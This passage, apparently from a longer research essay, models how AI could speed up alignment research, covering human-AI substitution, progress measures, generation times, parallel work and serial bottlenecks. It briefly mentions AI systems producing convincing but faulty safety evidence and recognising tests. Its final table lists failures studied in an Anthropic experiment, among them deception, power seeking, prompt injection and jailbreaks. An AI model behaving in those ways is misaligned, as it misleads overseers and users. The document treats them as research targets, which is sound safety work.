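The formula has a constant elasticity of substitution, equal to 1/(1 − θ) whatever the mix of inputs. The elasticity is infinite for the sum, 1 for the product and 0 for the strict bottleneck. The table again starts with human effort at 1 and AI effort at 50.

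| θ | Type of combination | Effect of 10 percent more human effort | Effect of ten times as much AI effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sum | R rises 0.2 percent | R rises 9.8-fold |
| 0 | Product (square root) | R rises 4.9 percent | R rises 3.2-fold |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | R rises 9.8 percent | R rises 1.8 percent |
| Minus infinity | Strict bottleneck | R rises 10 percent | None |

In the product row, 10 percent more human effort adds 4.9 percent, rather than the 10 percent of the earlier example, because the formula takes a square root. Doubling both inputs therefore doubles R, whereas in a plain product it would quadruple R. The formula is more sensible for hours of work, since a second team of the same people and machines should achieve about as much as the first. But an insight into how to spot a faulty safety test, like Romer's designs, can improve the work of any number of AI systems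 at once, so a plain product is a reasonable model of better understanding, though a poor model of hiring more supervisors.

As AI effort grows, a 10 percent increase in human effort raises R by a smaller and smaller percentage if θ is above 0. If θ is below 0, the percentage grows until it is almost 10. It stays the same only if θ is exactly 0.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones who revised Romer's equation) applies the formula to all the tasks in a research project. His earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and θ seemed to be below 0 in all of them and was about −1 in the median field. But that study compared projects with different people, so its θ measures how well one researcher can make up for another and may not apply to people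 and AI.

With θ at −1, even perfect machines would not speed up research much on their own. Jones considers a laboratory that spends a third of its budget on machines and other non-labour inputs, and the rest on people. If the non-labour inputs became infinitely productive, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. Removing the delays in the machine tasks would make progress 1.5 times as fast, and moving the money saved to the human tasks would add another factor of 1.5.

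The share of human tasks that AI takes over matters more. If infinitely good AI also did a quarter of the work that people do now, progress could be up to 4 times as fast. If it did 90 percent of that work, the limit would be 225 times. Suppose the same figures apply to alignment, and that directing and judging research is half of what alignment researchers do. If AI did the other half perfectly, progress would be at most 9 times as fast.

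There seems to be no estimate of θ for people and AI working on alignment, and estimating it would be difficult. Such estimates can depend heavily on how researchers measure the inputs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing at 2.58 using all research computing, which puts θ at about 0.6, and at −0.10 using only the largest experiments. The formula doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the margin of error includes 0, which would mean a strict bottleneck.

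### Whether supervision will stay scarce

A reply to Gietelink Oldenziel argues that directing AI researchers won't be the bottleneck for long. It suggests that AI systems will soon need less expert guidance and that the larger obstacle will be that developers don't dare use their most powerful systems, because they can't yet prevent a catastrophe.

In Tadepalli's model, every 1 percent rise in AI technology reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do by a fixed percentage. If judging alignment research is like other research tasks, AI will gradually take over more of it. AI might also make the remaining judgements easier. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith proposes using AI for experimental work on evaluation, so that research we can already check helps us check the rest.

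Bowkis and colleagues expect judging to get harder because more capable systems will design more elaborate experiments and have more ways to misbehave, all of which someone must test for. In the later stages they describe, AI systems propose new lines of research and increasingly write the safety assessments, while people decide which work to support, much as a funding body does. They believe that better training for reviewers and more structured debate would help, but that human judgement has limits these can't remove. Breaking a hard judgement into parts could also help if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question whether this is true for alignment.

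Human supervision can remain the main limit on research as AI takes over other work, which makes improving supervision more valuable. For example, a project might take 100 hours of human work, with 80 for programming and experiments and 20 for judging the results. Before AI takes over any of it, halving the judging time saves 10 hours, so the same people can complete about 11% more projects. Once AI does the other 80 hours, they can complete five times as many projects as before, and halving the judging time doubles that number.

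How scarce supervision is also depends on the problem. Anthropic has tested AI systems as alignment researchers on failures such as deception, for which public benchmarks provide a score, and it still regards human research time as the bottleneck there. When the score is trustworthy, extra AI labour can largely replace human labour, so adding the two is a fair approximation. When people have to decide what a score means, or whether it measures the right thing, a model that multiplies them, or a stricter one, is more plausible. Most large alignment problems probably involve both kinds of work, so I expect the second kind to matter more as AI makes the first easy.

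### What to work on before AI does most of the research

If human and AI contributions add, ordinary alignment research is a poor use of effort today, unless dangerous AI arrives before AI has sped up alignment research. Finnveden thinks much of the value of current research lies in that possibility. Otherwise, it is better to work on securing more AI labour and more time to use it, for example by protecting models from theft and preparing agreements to slow down.

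A funder who thinks human and AI work add together might also save money now to buy AI research later. Aaron Scher, writing in about 2023, explains why this could fail. AI labour might be so expensive that it is hardly a better deal than human labour was in 2023. A government might restrict the use of AI, or a developer might reserve its best system for alignment or cancer researchers for a few months.

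Saving looks even worse if contributions multiply, because people need years to learn a subject, no matter how much money is available at the end. Gietelink Oldenziel argues that the experience researchers gain today will be worth ten times as much at crunch time. In the earlier example, a 10 percent improvement in understanding adds 5 units of research when AI input is 50, and 50 units when it is 500. Gietelink Oldenziel also recommends pursuing ambitious ideas that the next generation of AI won't immediately make obsolete.

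One commenter asks whether current research is then mainly a way to train researchers. The reply in the thread is that this reading is valid, though not the intended one, and that the results matter too. In the model of Agrawal and colleagues, better AI raises scientific output more when a larger share of scientists are experts in using it, which is another reason for training. Developers could also design AI to work with people from the start. Jack Clark describes one such proposal, "co-improvement", in which people and AI systems choose problems and plan experiments together.

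The reply that supervision may not stay scarce supports investing instead in better methods for overseeing AI. Studying one problem helps with that problem, while better oversight lets developers use more powerful AI on every problem. If there are ten problems, the same effort might either improve understanding of one by 10 percent or let developers safely use 10 percent more AI on all ten. In the product model, the first choice adds 10 percent to progress on one problem, and the second adds 10 percent on all ten. In the sum model, the first adds 0.2 percent on one problem, and the second adds 9.8 percent on all ten. The additional AI would be useless only under a strict bottleneck, and even then, better oversight methods would help if they made human judgement faster or more accurate.

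Gietelink Oldenziel's side of the thread objects that nobody can measure whether oversight has made a powerful system safe enough to use. Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from 99 percent to 0.0001 percent, and there is no sound way to choose between them without a better scientific understanding of AI. The other side answers that developers only need to compare particular plans, and can ask whether their safety team is equally worried about each. Comparing plans is easier than estimating absolute risk, but the team's worry is still a human judgement about a hard problem, so it is useful only if the team understands the systems well enough to worry about the right things.

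The thread also suggests three priorities for the years before AI can do most of the research. The first is the oversight needed to use AI safely. The second is work that AI will struggle to speed up, such as policy and very conceptual research. The third is to spend a few years turning such problems into ones that AI can help with, as the theory team at the Alignment Research Center is trying to do. If such a team found a precise test for a solution, many AI systems could search for solutions that pass it, and people would no longer have to judge each attempt.

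## How the choice of measure changes the answer

A precise test for solutions would also give alignment researchers a way to measure their progress. The same progress can add on one scale and multiply on another, so their choice of measure matters.

Suppose a field's A goes from 100 to 200, 400 and 800 in successive years. Each yearly gain is twice the last, so progress multiplies. If we count doublings of A instead, the same research goes from 0 to 1, 2 and 3. The count rises by one every year, so progress adds.

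Counting doublings of A means taking its logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition: log(a × b) = log a + log b. If A grows by a constant factor each period, log A grows by a constant amount, so the feedback exponent m is 1 for A and 0 for log A.

Raising A to a power changes m less drastically. If A has exponent m, then A^p has exponent 1 − (1 − m)/p for any positive p. For example, if m is 0 for A, it is 1/2 for A^2. The same formula explains why an m of 0 for TFP became 0.3 when A multiplied labour alone. But no positive power changes an m of 1 or moves m from one side of 1 to the other.

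Ord notes that some papers describe chess programs as improving only linearly, in contrast to AI in other fields. These papers measure progress in Elo ratings, the scale chess players use, which is logarithmic in playing strength. A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one, so every decade a program that gains 400 points multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by ten. Ord thinks it is unclear whether "linear" or "exponential" describes this better.

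### Points on an index, factors of computing power

AI progress as a whole has the same ambiguity. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its Capabilities Index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. One of those models, o1-mini, scored 136.6, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026 (90 percent interval: 159.3 to 165.8).

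The computing power needed for a fixed result falls by some factor each year, and Cunningham and colleagues use a factor of three. In their data, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to the index, so efficiency that triples every year should add about 7 points a year. Computing power for training has grown four- to fivefold a year, which should add another 9 or 10. The total is a little above the 14 points that Epoch found, which is reasonably close for such rough figures.

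We could also define capability as an exponential function of the index. For convenience, Cunningham and colleagues use e raised to the power of the score, so a gain of 14 points multiplies capability by about 1.2 million. If we used 2^(score/14) instead, capability would double every year. The benchmark results are the same in all three cases, so we can't use them to decide which description is right.

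A percentage change in the index has no meaning either. Globaia, which charts the scores, explains that the scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only distances between models matter. GPT-5's score is 15 percent higher, but it would be 67 percent higher if the fixed values were 30 and 50. On another version of the scale, Epoch AI has put the yearly improvement at about 0.6 units, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. That gap is 12.4 points on the current scale. Philippon's comparison of constant gains with constant percentage growth needs a measure with a meaningful zero, so it can't be applied to the index.

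Epoch AI estimates that the line has also steepened, with the frontier rising by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, though scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. If the index is roughly a logarithm of efficiency and hardware combined, a steeper line means their combined growth rate rose. This alone doesn't show self-sustaining acceleration, since companies were also adding staff and computers.

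### One word, many efficiencies

Doubling efficiency has a natural meaning, unlike doubling the index. It means getting the same result with half the computing power. But efficiency depends on which result is chosen. The table lists estimates from several research teams. The first four come from Tadepalli's collection and the rest from Cunningham and colleagues' collection. Figures originally given as halving times appear here as yearly factors.

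| What becomes more efficient | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Running open models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 |
| Training language models to a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Training image classifiers to a fixed performance | 2.5 | 1.4–8 |
| Training, counting only gains that don't depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.1 | None given |
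| First stage of training, small models | 1.5 | None given |
| First stage of training, largest models | 2.5 | None given |
| The whole of model development, lower estimate | 3.5 | None given |
| The whole of model development, higher estimate | 10 | None given |

(The range in the first row is a 90 percent interval. The other two are 95 percent intervals.)

Better data would narrow some of these ranges, but the estimates would still disagree somewhat because they measure different things. Over five years, an annual factor of 1.5 compounds to a gain of about 8-fold, and a factor of 2.5 to almost 100-fold. Both factors could be accurate, one for small models and the other for large ones. Estimates of how fast prices fall vary even more. Tadepalli cites falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year in the price of a fixed level of capability, depending on the benchmark and the score, but these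 also include the effects of cheaper hardware and changes in companies' pricing.

### What A should stand for

Ord is concerned that people who model AI improving AI rarely define A clearly. People disagree about what intelligence is. Some measure it by what a system can do, others by how efficiently it learns. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems from least to most intelligent, the ranking would give only their order, so it wouldn't show whether the step from the tenth system to the eleventh was larger than the step from the first to the second.

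Using efficiency for A avoids this problem but leaves out much of what matters. Ord doubts that unlimited computing power would let current kinds of AI excel at tasks whose results no algorithm can score, and much of alignment research consists of such tasks. If he is right, efficiency could rise without limit while a broader measure levelled off.

Tadepalli points out that the level of AI technology "has no natural units", so data can't determine β on its own. Suppose a 1 percent rise in technology makes AI systems 1 percent more efficient, and β is 0.9. If we instead measure technology by the square of its level, a 1 percent rise makes systems half a percent more efficient, and β is 0.45. Dividing the efficiency effect by β gives 1.11 with either measure. Tadepalli therefore uses ratios of growth rates that don't depend on the units of technology, such as the growth rate of efficiency divided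 by that of research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues make a similar point about the index. If each point were ten times as large, their threshold of 15 percent per point and their estimate of 9 percent would both grow tenfold (compounded continuously), and the estimate would still be below the threshold.

These ratios have a definite meaning for capabilities because efficiency feeds back into research. Alignment research has no such feedback loop to fix its units. If its level, S, doubles once for every two doublings of A, then S² doubles once for every doubling of A, and S² may be just as reasonable a measure. Comparing growth rates therefore can't show whether alignment is falling behind unless we also know how much alignment progress a system of a given capability requires.

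### Candidate measures for alignment

Researchers could measure how often a model deceives its users or breaks some other rule on a set of test tasks. Suppose this failure rate starts at 10 percent and falls by 2 percentage points a year.

| Year | Failure rate | Success rate | Average tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% | 10 |
| 1 | 8% | 92% | 12.5 |
| 2 | 6% | 94% | 16.7 |
| 3 | 4% | 96% | 25 |
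| 4 | 2% | 98% | 50 |
| 5 | 0% | 100% | No limit |

The success rate rises in a straight line, with an m of 0. The number of tasks per failure has an m of 2 and goes to infinity in year 5, when the system stops failing at these tasks. Ord uses this kind of example to show that a measure can go to infinity without anything infinite happening in the world.

Doubling the number of tasks per failure means half as many failures in the same amount of work, while a success rate of 90 percent can't double. But low failure rates are hard to measure. To be 95 percent confident that a model fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, researchers need about 3,000 tasks in a row without a failure, and each halving of the limit doubles that number. The result also applies only to tasks like those in the test. And if people give the model ten times as much work while its failure rate halves, the number of failures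 still rises fivefold.

Some alignment researchers try to explain how the calculations inside a model produce its behaviour. One measure of their progress is the share of the computation that people understand. That share can double from 10 percent to 20, but it can't double once it passes 50 percent. Researchers could instead count how many times the unexplained share halves, for example from 40 percent to 20 and then 10, much as Tadepalli does with the share of tasks that only humans can do.

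Halvings are easy to define here but may not be very useful, since a hidden goal could lie in the last 5 percent. The total also changes as models grow. Suppose researchers understand 20 of the 100 parts of one model, then 40 of the 1,000 parts of its successor. The amount they understand has doubled, but the share has fallen from 20 percent to 4 percent. Researchers would also need to decide what counts as a part and whether all parts matter equally.

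**The cost of a given level of assurance** is the closest counterpart to algorithmic efficiency. Researchers could hold a model and a standard constant, such as 95 percent confidence that the model fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, and record how much it costs to meet the standard. If 3,000 tests at $10 each are enough, the cost is $30,000. If better tools cut the price of a test to $5, the cost halves, and A, defined as the inverse of the cost, doubles.

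As with efficiency, though, the answer depends on the standard. Easy checks might become ten times cheaper while nobody can provide stronger assurance. The measure is undefined for a standard nobody has met, so it can't show how close researchers are to meeting it. It also requires people to agree that the evidence meets the standard. If AI systems become better at producing convincing but faulty evidence, as Bowkis and colleagues fear, assurance would appear cheaper when it was only less reliable.

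**The capability level up to which methods work.** Suppose a method for detecting hidden goals worked on every system up to GPT-5's level, which is 150 on Epoch's index, and failed on more capable ones. Doubling that score would be meaningless because the index has no natural zero, but the method's distance from the frontier would still be useful to measure. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the method would have been 12.5 points behind, or ten months, since GPT-5 came out in August 2025.

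The ten months would be the same on any scale that ranks the models in the same order. Unlike the other three, this measure also relates alignment directly to capabilities. But a general index may be a poor guide to the abilities that defeat an alignment method, such as recognising a test. Researchers might also discover the limit only when the method fails.

### Claims that survive a change of measure

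The date on which researchers reach a stated goal doesn't depend on the scale. In the table of failure rates, the model reaches a 4 percent failure rate in year 3, the same year it reaches 96 percent success and 25 tasks per failure. The order of events doesn't depend on the scale either, so we can ask whether a method will work on a given system by the time a company releases that system.

For a fixed list of goals, the time between one and the next is also the same on every scale, but whether the goals are equally far apart depends on the scale. In the same table, going from 8 percent to 6, 4 and 2 percent takes a year each time. Going from 10 percent to 5, 2.5 and 1.25 percent takes two and a half years, then 15 months, then seven and a half months. Anyone who claims that alignment research is speeding up because the intervals are shrinking therefore needs to justify the choice of goals.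 Similarly, a guess that researchers have done a tenth of the work on alignment depends on what counts as a unit of work.

Changing the measure can change whether progress adds or multiplies, its percentage growth rate and the exact value of m. It can even change whether growth is faster than exponential. In an example based on Ord's, A grows by about 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If this pattern continues, A grows faster than any exponential, but its logarithm grows quadratically, which is slower than exponential.

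Ord shows that a curve turning vertical is a more robust result, because if A goes to infinity on a certain date, so does log A. But this holds only between measures that grow without limit together, and the success rate in the table only reaches 100 percent.

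## How much of the research must be done in sequence

Whether A can go to infinity depends on time as well as on the measure. Research compounds only when people or AI systems use one advance to make the next, and each round takes time because someone has to design a new system, train it, test it and put it to work. The equations so far leave out this delay. In them, every small gain in A speeds up research immediately, as if a bank paid interest every instant instead of once a year.

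Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, and he thinks models of AI research have neglected it. His analogy is a microphone that picks up sound from its own speaker. If the speaker is 30 metres away, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to arrive, so the volume rises in steps we usually don't notice. In AI research, a step can last months or years.

### Rounds of a fixed length

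The earlier field with m = 2 starts at A = 100 and progresses at 10 a year. With continuous feedback, A goes to infinity in year 10. If the field could use its results only once a year, it would gain A²/1,000 each year, which is 10 in the first year and 12.1 in the second.

| Year | A with continuous feedback | A with one round a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 180 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 429 |
| 10 | Infinite | 613 |
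| 15 | No value | About 1.6 million |
| 20 | No value | A number with 106 digits |

An exponential curve gains digits at a steady rate. In the last column, the number of digits roughly doubles each year towards the end, so A eventually outgrows any exponential. But A never becomes infinite, because by any given date the field has completed a finite number of rounds, each adding a finite amount.

Ord shows that larger gains can't make growth vertical as long as the generation time stays above some minimum. If progress comes in rounds of fixed length and the gains rise more than proportionally with A, growth is always faster than exponential but never vertical. With continuous feedback, that kind of growth occurs only in a narrow range of cases, such as when the rate of progress is proportional to A × log A.

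### Fitting infinitely many rounds into a few years

For A to reach infinity by some date, the rounds have to get shorter. Ord gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI systems taking over the work of making computers faster. Suppose the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total.

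Ord proves that a curve made of such rounds turns vertical only if it meets both of two conditions. The generation times must shrink fast enough that their total is finite, which he calls the Zeno condition, and the gains must add up without limit, which he calls the boundlessness condition.

Even if generation times approach zero, they may not shrink fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. If the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length grows without limit. About 12,000 rounds fit into the first ten years and about 270 million into the first twenty, but the number is finite for any finite period. The condition that A grow without bound over successive rounds is much easier to meet. Adding 1 to A in every round is enough, so even additive progress can grow without limit in a finite time if the rounds shrink fast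 enough.

The theorem is about whether A reaches infinity in finite time, and it's a poor guide to how fast a field will move in the meantime. Ord compares two loops. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second loop reaches infinity in finite time. But if A starts at 1 in both, then after two years and one month it has 620 digits in the first loop and is about 3 in the second. After a century, roughly seven months before it goes to infinity, A in the second loop is still only about 500.

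Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops in AI development take decades, such as inventing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. Training a better model takes months. An AI system can redesign the software around itself in seconds, but he expects such improvements to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

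If a minimum generation time meant that no doubling could take less than a month, the computers in Solomonoff's example would be 64 times as fast after four years, instead of infinitely fast. Growth would then be exponential again, but at a far higher rate, with speed doubling every month. After five years the computers would be about 260,000 times as fast.

Ord considers it plausible that progress in AI as a whole starts out exponential at human speed, accelerates while AI shortens the rounds, becomes exponential again when the rounds can't get any shorter, and levels off as A nears some limit. The second exponential phase depends on each round multiplying A by a constant factor. If each round adds a constant amount instead, progress in that phase is linear, with a steeper slope than it had before AI began shortening the rounds.

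By contrast, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Ord's argument doesn't rule out rapid acceleration over those six years, but a minimum generation time would end the acceleration before A became infinite. Ord doesn't find this limit reassuring, because if AI made research a steady ten times faster, companies would still make a decade of progress every year.

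He also warns that nobody can tell from a limited period of data whether growth will turn vertical without making strong assumptions about the equation. An elasticity above 1 is some evidence that it will, but the outcome depends on how the gains and generation times behave from then on. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

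### How many researchers can work at once

Within a round, a larger workforce helps only if researchers can divide up the work. Jones's duplication parameter λ allows for some wasted effort but sets no upper limit on the speed of progress. With λ at one half, 100 times as many researchers make progress 10 times as fast, and 10,000 times as many make it 100 times as fast.

Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, finds this implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers would double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many tests at once,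 but someone would have to build it first.

He calls such tools parallelization technology. In his model, effective research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the amount that current tools can divide up, coordinate and put back together. If a company can run 20 million AI researchers but can usefully coordinate only 2 million, another 20 million won't help. He thinks the supply of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, which would explain why economists could leave out the limit set by tools.

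Trammell distinguishes three cases by how quickly the tools improve. If they improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual models still hold. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology improves, research still accelerates without limit, but less quickly. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but won't keep raising it.

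The equation for fully automated research shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose the number of AI researchers who can usefully work at once grows in proportion to A^p, and this number is the tighter limit from the start. The exponent on A is then 1 + λp − β, so growth keeps accelerating only if p is greater than β/λ, which is 1/r. The table uses the earlier values of 1 for λ and 0.72 for β, with a first doubling that takes 4.5 months.

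| How fast the limit rises | What happens to growth | Time until growth is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to A (p = 1) | It accelerates as in the usual model | About 23 months |
| More slowly (p = 0.85) | It accelerates, but less quickly | About 47 months |
| More slowly still (p = 0.72) | It stays exponential | Never |

A fairly small change in p doubles the waiting time, and a slightly larger one eliminates the acceleration. We can't infer p from past estimates of r if the limit didn't matter in the past.

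No company could run every possible experiment at once, however many chips it had. Trammell points out that even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, far too many even to store. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and they choose better after seeing earlier results. Within a single training run, some calculations also have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at the same time, but only technical advances such as faster chips make each run shorter.

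AIs doing research should be much easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with everything its colleagues know, and copies can share code and results without years of training. Trammell therefore expects a large jump in how many researchers can work together when AI replaces people. After that, progress may depend on how fast coordination methods improve. But copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

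Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion, partly because AI researchers may become more intelligent as well as more numerous. But he notes that hardly anyone has studied how fast the limit on parallel work rises. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. Researchers could then see at what group size extra agents stop helping, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

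### Alignment work that takes decades

The same issue came up in alignment long before AI systems could do research. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, asked whether faster economic growth makes a good outcome from AI less likely. (FAI means "friendly AI", roughly what people now call aligned AI.) He thought the most likely reason for failure was how much serial research a strong enough theory would require. Faster growth would put more people to work on safety, but he argued that work on unfriendly AI is probably easier to divide among many people than safety work is. *Economic growth and parallelization of work* explains that safety work probably depends more on insights that build on one another.

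In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Wei Dai gave an example in which unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000, and people currently do 10 units a year on the first and 1 on the second. With no economic growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If growth raises both kinds of work by 5 percent a year, it arrives in about 35. Either way, people complete 100 units of safety work before unfriendly AI arrives, so growth makes no difference if only the total counts. But research that takes 40 years from start to finish can be completed in time only if there is no growth.

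A toy model from a later debate among alignment researchers illustrates the same point with a fixed amount of work. In the model, solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Researchers can do 900 of them in separate five-year pieces, all at the same time if there are enough people. The other 100 are four pieces that take 25 years each, and nobody can finish any of them sooner.

| Researchers | Years to finish |
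|---|---|
| 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 50 |
| 40 | 25 |
| 400 | 25 |
| 40,000 | 25 |

Forty people are enough to finish in 25 years. Four of them work on the long pieces, and the other 36 complete the rest in the same time. Up to 40 people, the model behaves like the additive picture, in which twice as many researchers finish in half the time. Beyond 40, adding researchers doesn't shorten the time. If dangerous AI is 24 years away, no number of researchers can finish before it arrives, and neither can Finnveden's hundreds of thousands of AI researchers if they work at human speed.

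In the model, a project can complete nine tenths of the research and still make success impossible. Suppose dangerous AI is 26 years away, and a project would immediately complete all 900 years of the parallel work but make dangerous AI arrive two years sooner. The long pieces of research need 25 years, and only 24 would remain.

These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends entirely on whether any necessary piece of alignment research takes that long. People who think some piece will are usually thinking of theory. It's hard to see how a larger team could have produced general relativity in a few months. Some fields also advance only when a new generation learns the existing concepts, sees what is wrong with them and invents better ones. If alignment needs three such changes, five years is probably too short, however many people join. In contrast, thousands of people can work at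 the same time on studying how existing models behave.

We also may not know in advance which pieces of research will take a long time. A theory that seems to need decades of thought might turn out to be unnecessary after a few hundred experiments, which researchers could run in parallel.

### When the researchers think faster

According to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects there could soon be billions of AI agents that think much faster than people. Faster thinking can shorten a 25-year piece of research that must be done in sequence, but adding more agents can't.

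How much it helps depends on how much of the work goes faster. If AI speeds up a share s of a 25-year piece tenfold and leaves the rest unchanged, the piece takes

25 × [(1 − s) + s/10] years

The first term is the part that stays slow, and the second is the part that AI speeds up.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Years needed if that share goes 10 times as fast | Years needed if it goes 100 times as fast |
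|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 13.8 | 12.6 |
| 80 percent | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| 90 percent | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| 95 percent | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 percent | 2.5 | 0.25 |

If half of the work stays slow, doing the rest 100 times as fast instead of 10 times saves little additional time, because even infinitely fast thinking would leave 12.5 years of work. Raising the share of work that is sped up from 80 to 95 percent, at 10 times the speed, saves more time than keeping the share at 80 percent and raising the speed from 10 to 100 times.

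Reading papers, working through proofs and writing code are likely to go much faster. Training runs may not, and researchers may have to wait just as long for a model capable enough to show the failure they are studying. People also need time to understand a new theory and decide whether to rely on it. A purely mathematical piece of work might therefore take a couple of years or less, while one that depends on a series of large experiments might still take a decade.

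The table assumes that AI helps from the first day. If it arrives after ten years of human work and then speeds up 80 percent of what remains tenfold, the last 15 years shrink to 4.2 and the whole piece takes 14.2 years. Each year of work that people do before AI arrives brings the finish forward by about three and a half months. In Finnveden's example, where only the total amount of work mattered, five years of human work saved less than a day. If some of alignment research has to happen in sequence, people have good reason to start on that part now, even if they expect AI to do most of the research later.

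Faster thinking also brings the deadline closer. 80,000 Hours reports that METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and found its AI improving twice as fast as the year before, largely because AI was doing the work. If dangerous AI is 20 years away at the old pace, and AI speeds up 90 percent of capabilities research tenfold, it arrives in 3.8 years. A 25-year alignment project with 80 percent of its work sped up tenfold still takes 7 years, so it finishes too late with or without the speedup. It would finish first only if AI sped up about 94 percent of the work.

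If AI speeds up the same share of alignment and capabilities research by the same factor, the field that would have finished first still does. The order therefore depends on whether alignment has more slow steps than capabilities research, as Yudkowsky claimed in 2013.

### Whether alignment is the more sequential field

Christiano doubted that claim at the time. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, he listed five assumptions behind the argument against faster growth. One was that the main difficulty in developing a theory of stable goals, compared with work on unfriendly AI, is serial depth. Others were that AI would come quite soon and that such a theory would determine whether it turned out well. He couldn't see how to defend a probability above one half for any of the five, and put the chance that all were true below 1 percent.

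Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make an event look unlikely by breaking it into a long list of requirements. For a moon landing, some requirements would prove unnecessary, and others would become likely once earlier ones were met. He also thought some of Christiano's claims were about 90 percent likely. His objection to multiplying the probabilities is fair, because five claims at one half each have a 3 percent chance of all being true only if they are independent. The chance could be much higher if they tend to be true together.

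It doesn't answer Christiano's doubt about serial depth itself, which neither of them had measured. He thought serial depth was unlikely to be the main difficulty, which is a narrower claim than saying that safety research divides easily among many people. Serial depth could still be one difficulty among several.

The case for the claim looks weaker now than it did in 2013, at least for alignment research as a whole. Yudkowsky was thinking of a theory that would keep an AI system's goals stable while it improved itself. Much of today's alignment research consists of experiments on existing models, which different teams can run at the same time. Capabilities research also has slow steps, since each new generation of models must be trained. But if alignment turns out to need a new theory, even a large number of experiments may not replace it, and the long sequential parts of the work would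 again determine when it is finished.

Trammell's proposed experiment could provide some evidence. Researchers could give groups of AI agents of different sizes an alignment problem and a capabilities problem, each with a clear score, and compare how much adding agents helps on each. The experiment would miss the theoretical work that Yudkowsky had in mind, because nobody knows how to score it. A trial lasting a few weeks also can't reveal a step that takes years.

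Even experimental alignment research may fall behind if the time between model generations shrinks. Suppose a thorough safety study of a new model takes six months. If a company builds a new generation every year, the study ends well before the next model arrives. If the company builds one every two months, it finishes three more generations during the study, and each may have failures that earlier ones lacked. AI that speeds up 80 percent of the study tenfold would cut it to about seven weeks, just short enough to finish before the next model. If AI speeds up only half of the study tenfold, the study still takes more than three months, and the next model is finished first.

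## What experiments show about AI speeding up alignment research

The calculations so far assume that AI speeds up some share of alignment research by some factor. Several experiments in 2026 show which parts of this research AI agents can already do, though none measures how much faster the whole field would progress.

If AI makes alignment researchers three times as fast and nothing else changes, the constant k in the general equation triples and the feedback exponent m stays the same. Gains compound only if the results of alignment research make later alignment research faster. Better AI models can also keep making researchers faster, but those gains come from capabilities research.

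### Ten failures that come with a score

The most extensive experiment comes from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built teams of research agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave each team one alignment failure to fix in a small open model. Each failure had three to five public benchmarks for the agents to improve on and a held-out test that they never saw.

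| Failure | What the model does wrong | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | False premises in longer conversations |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | A new family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | Tasks that involve using software tools |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful action for a needless advantage | Unseen text-adventure games |
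| Deception | Says under pressure what it privately holds to be false | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Checking summaries for consistency |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Stories about people in new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | Cases under European data protection law |
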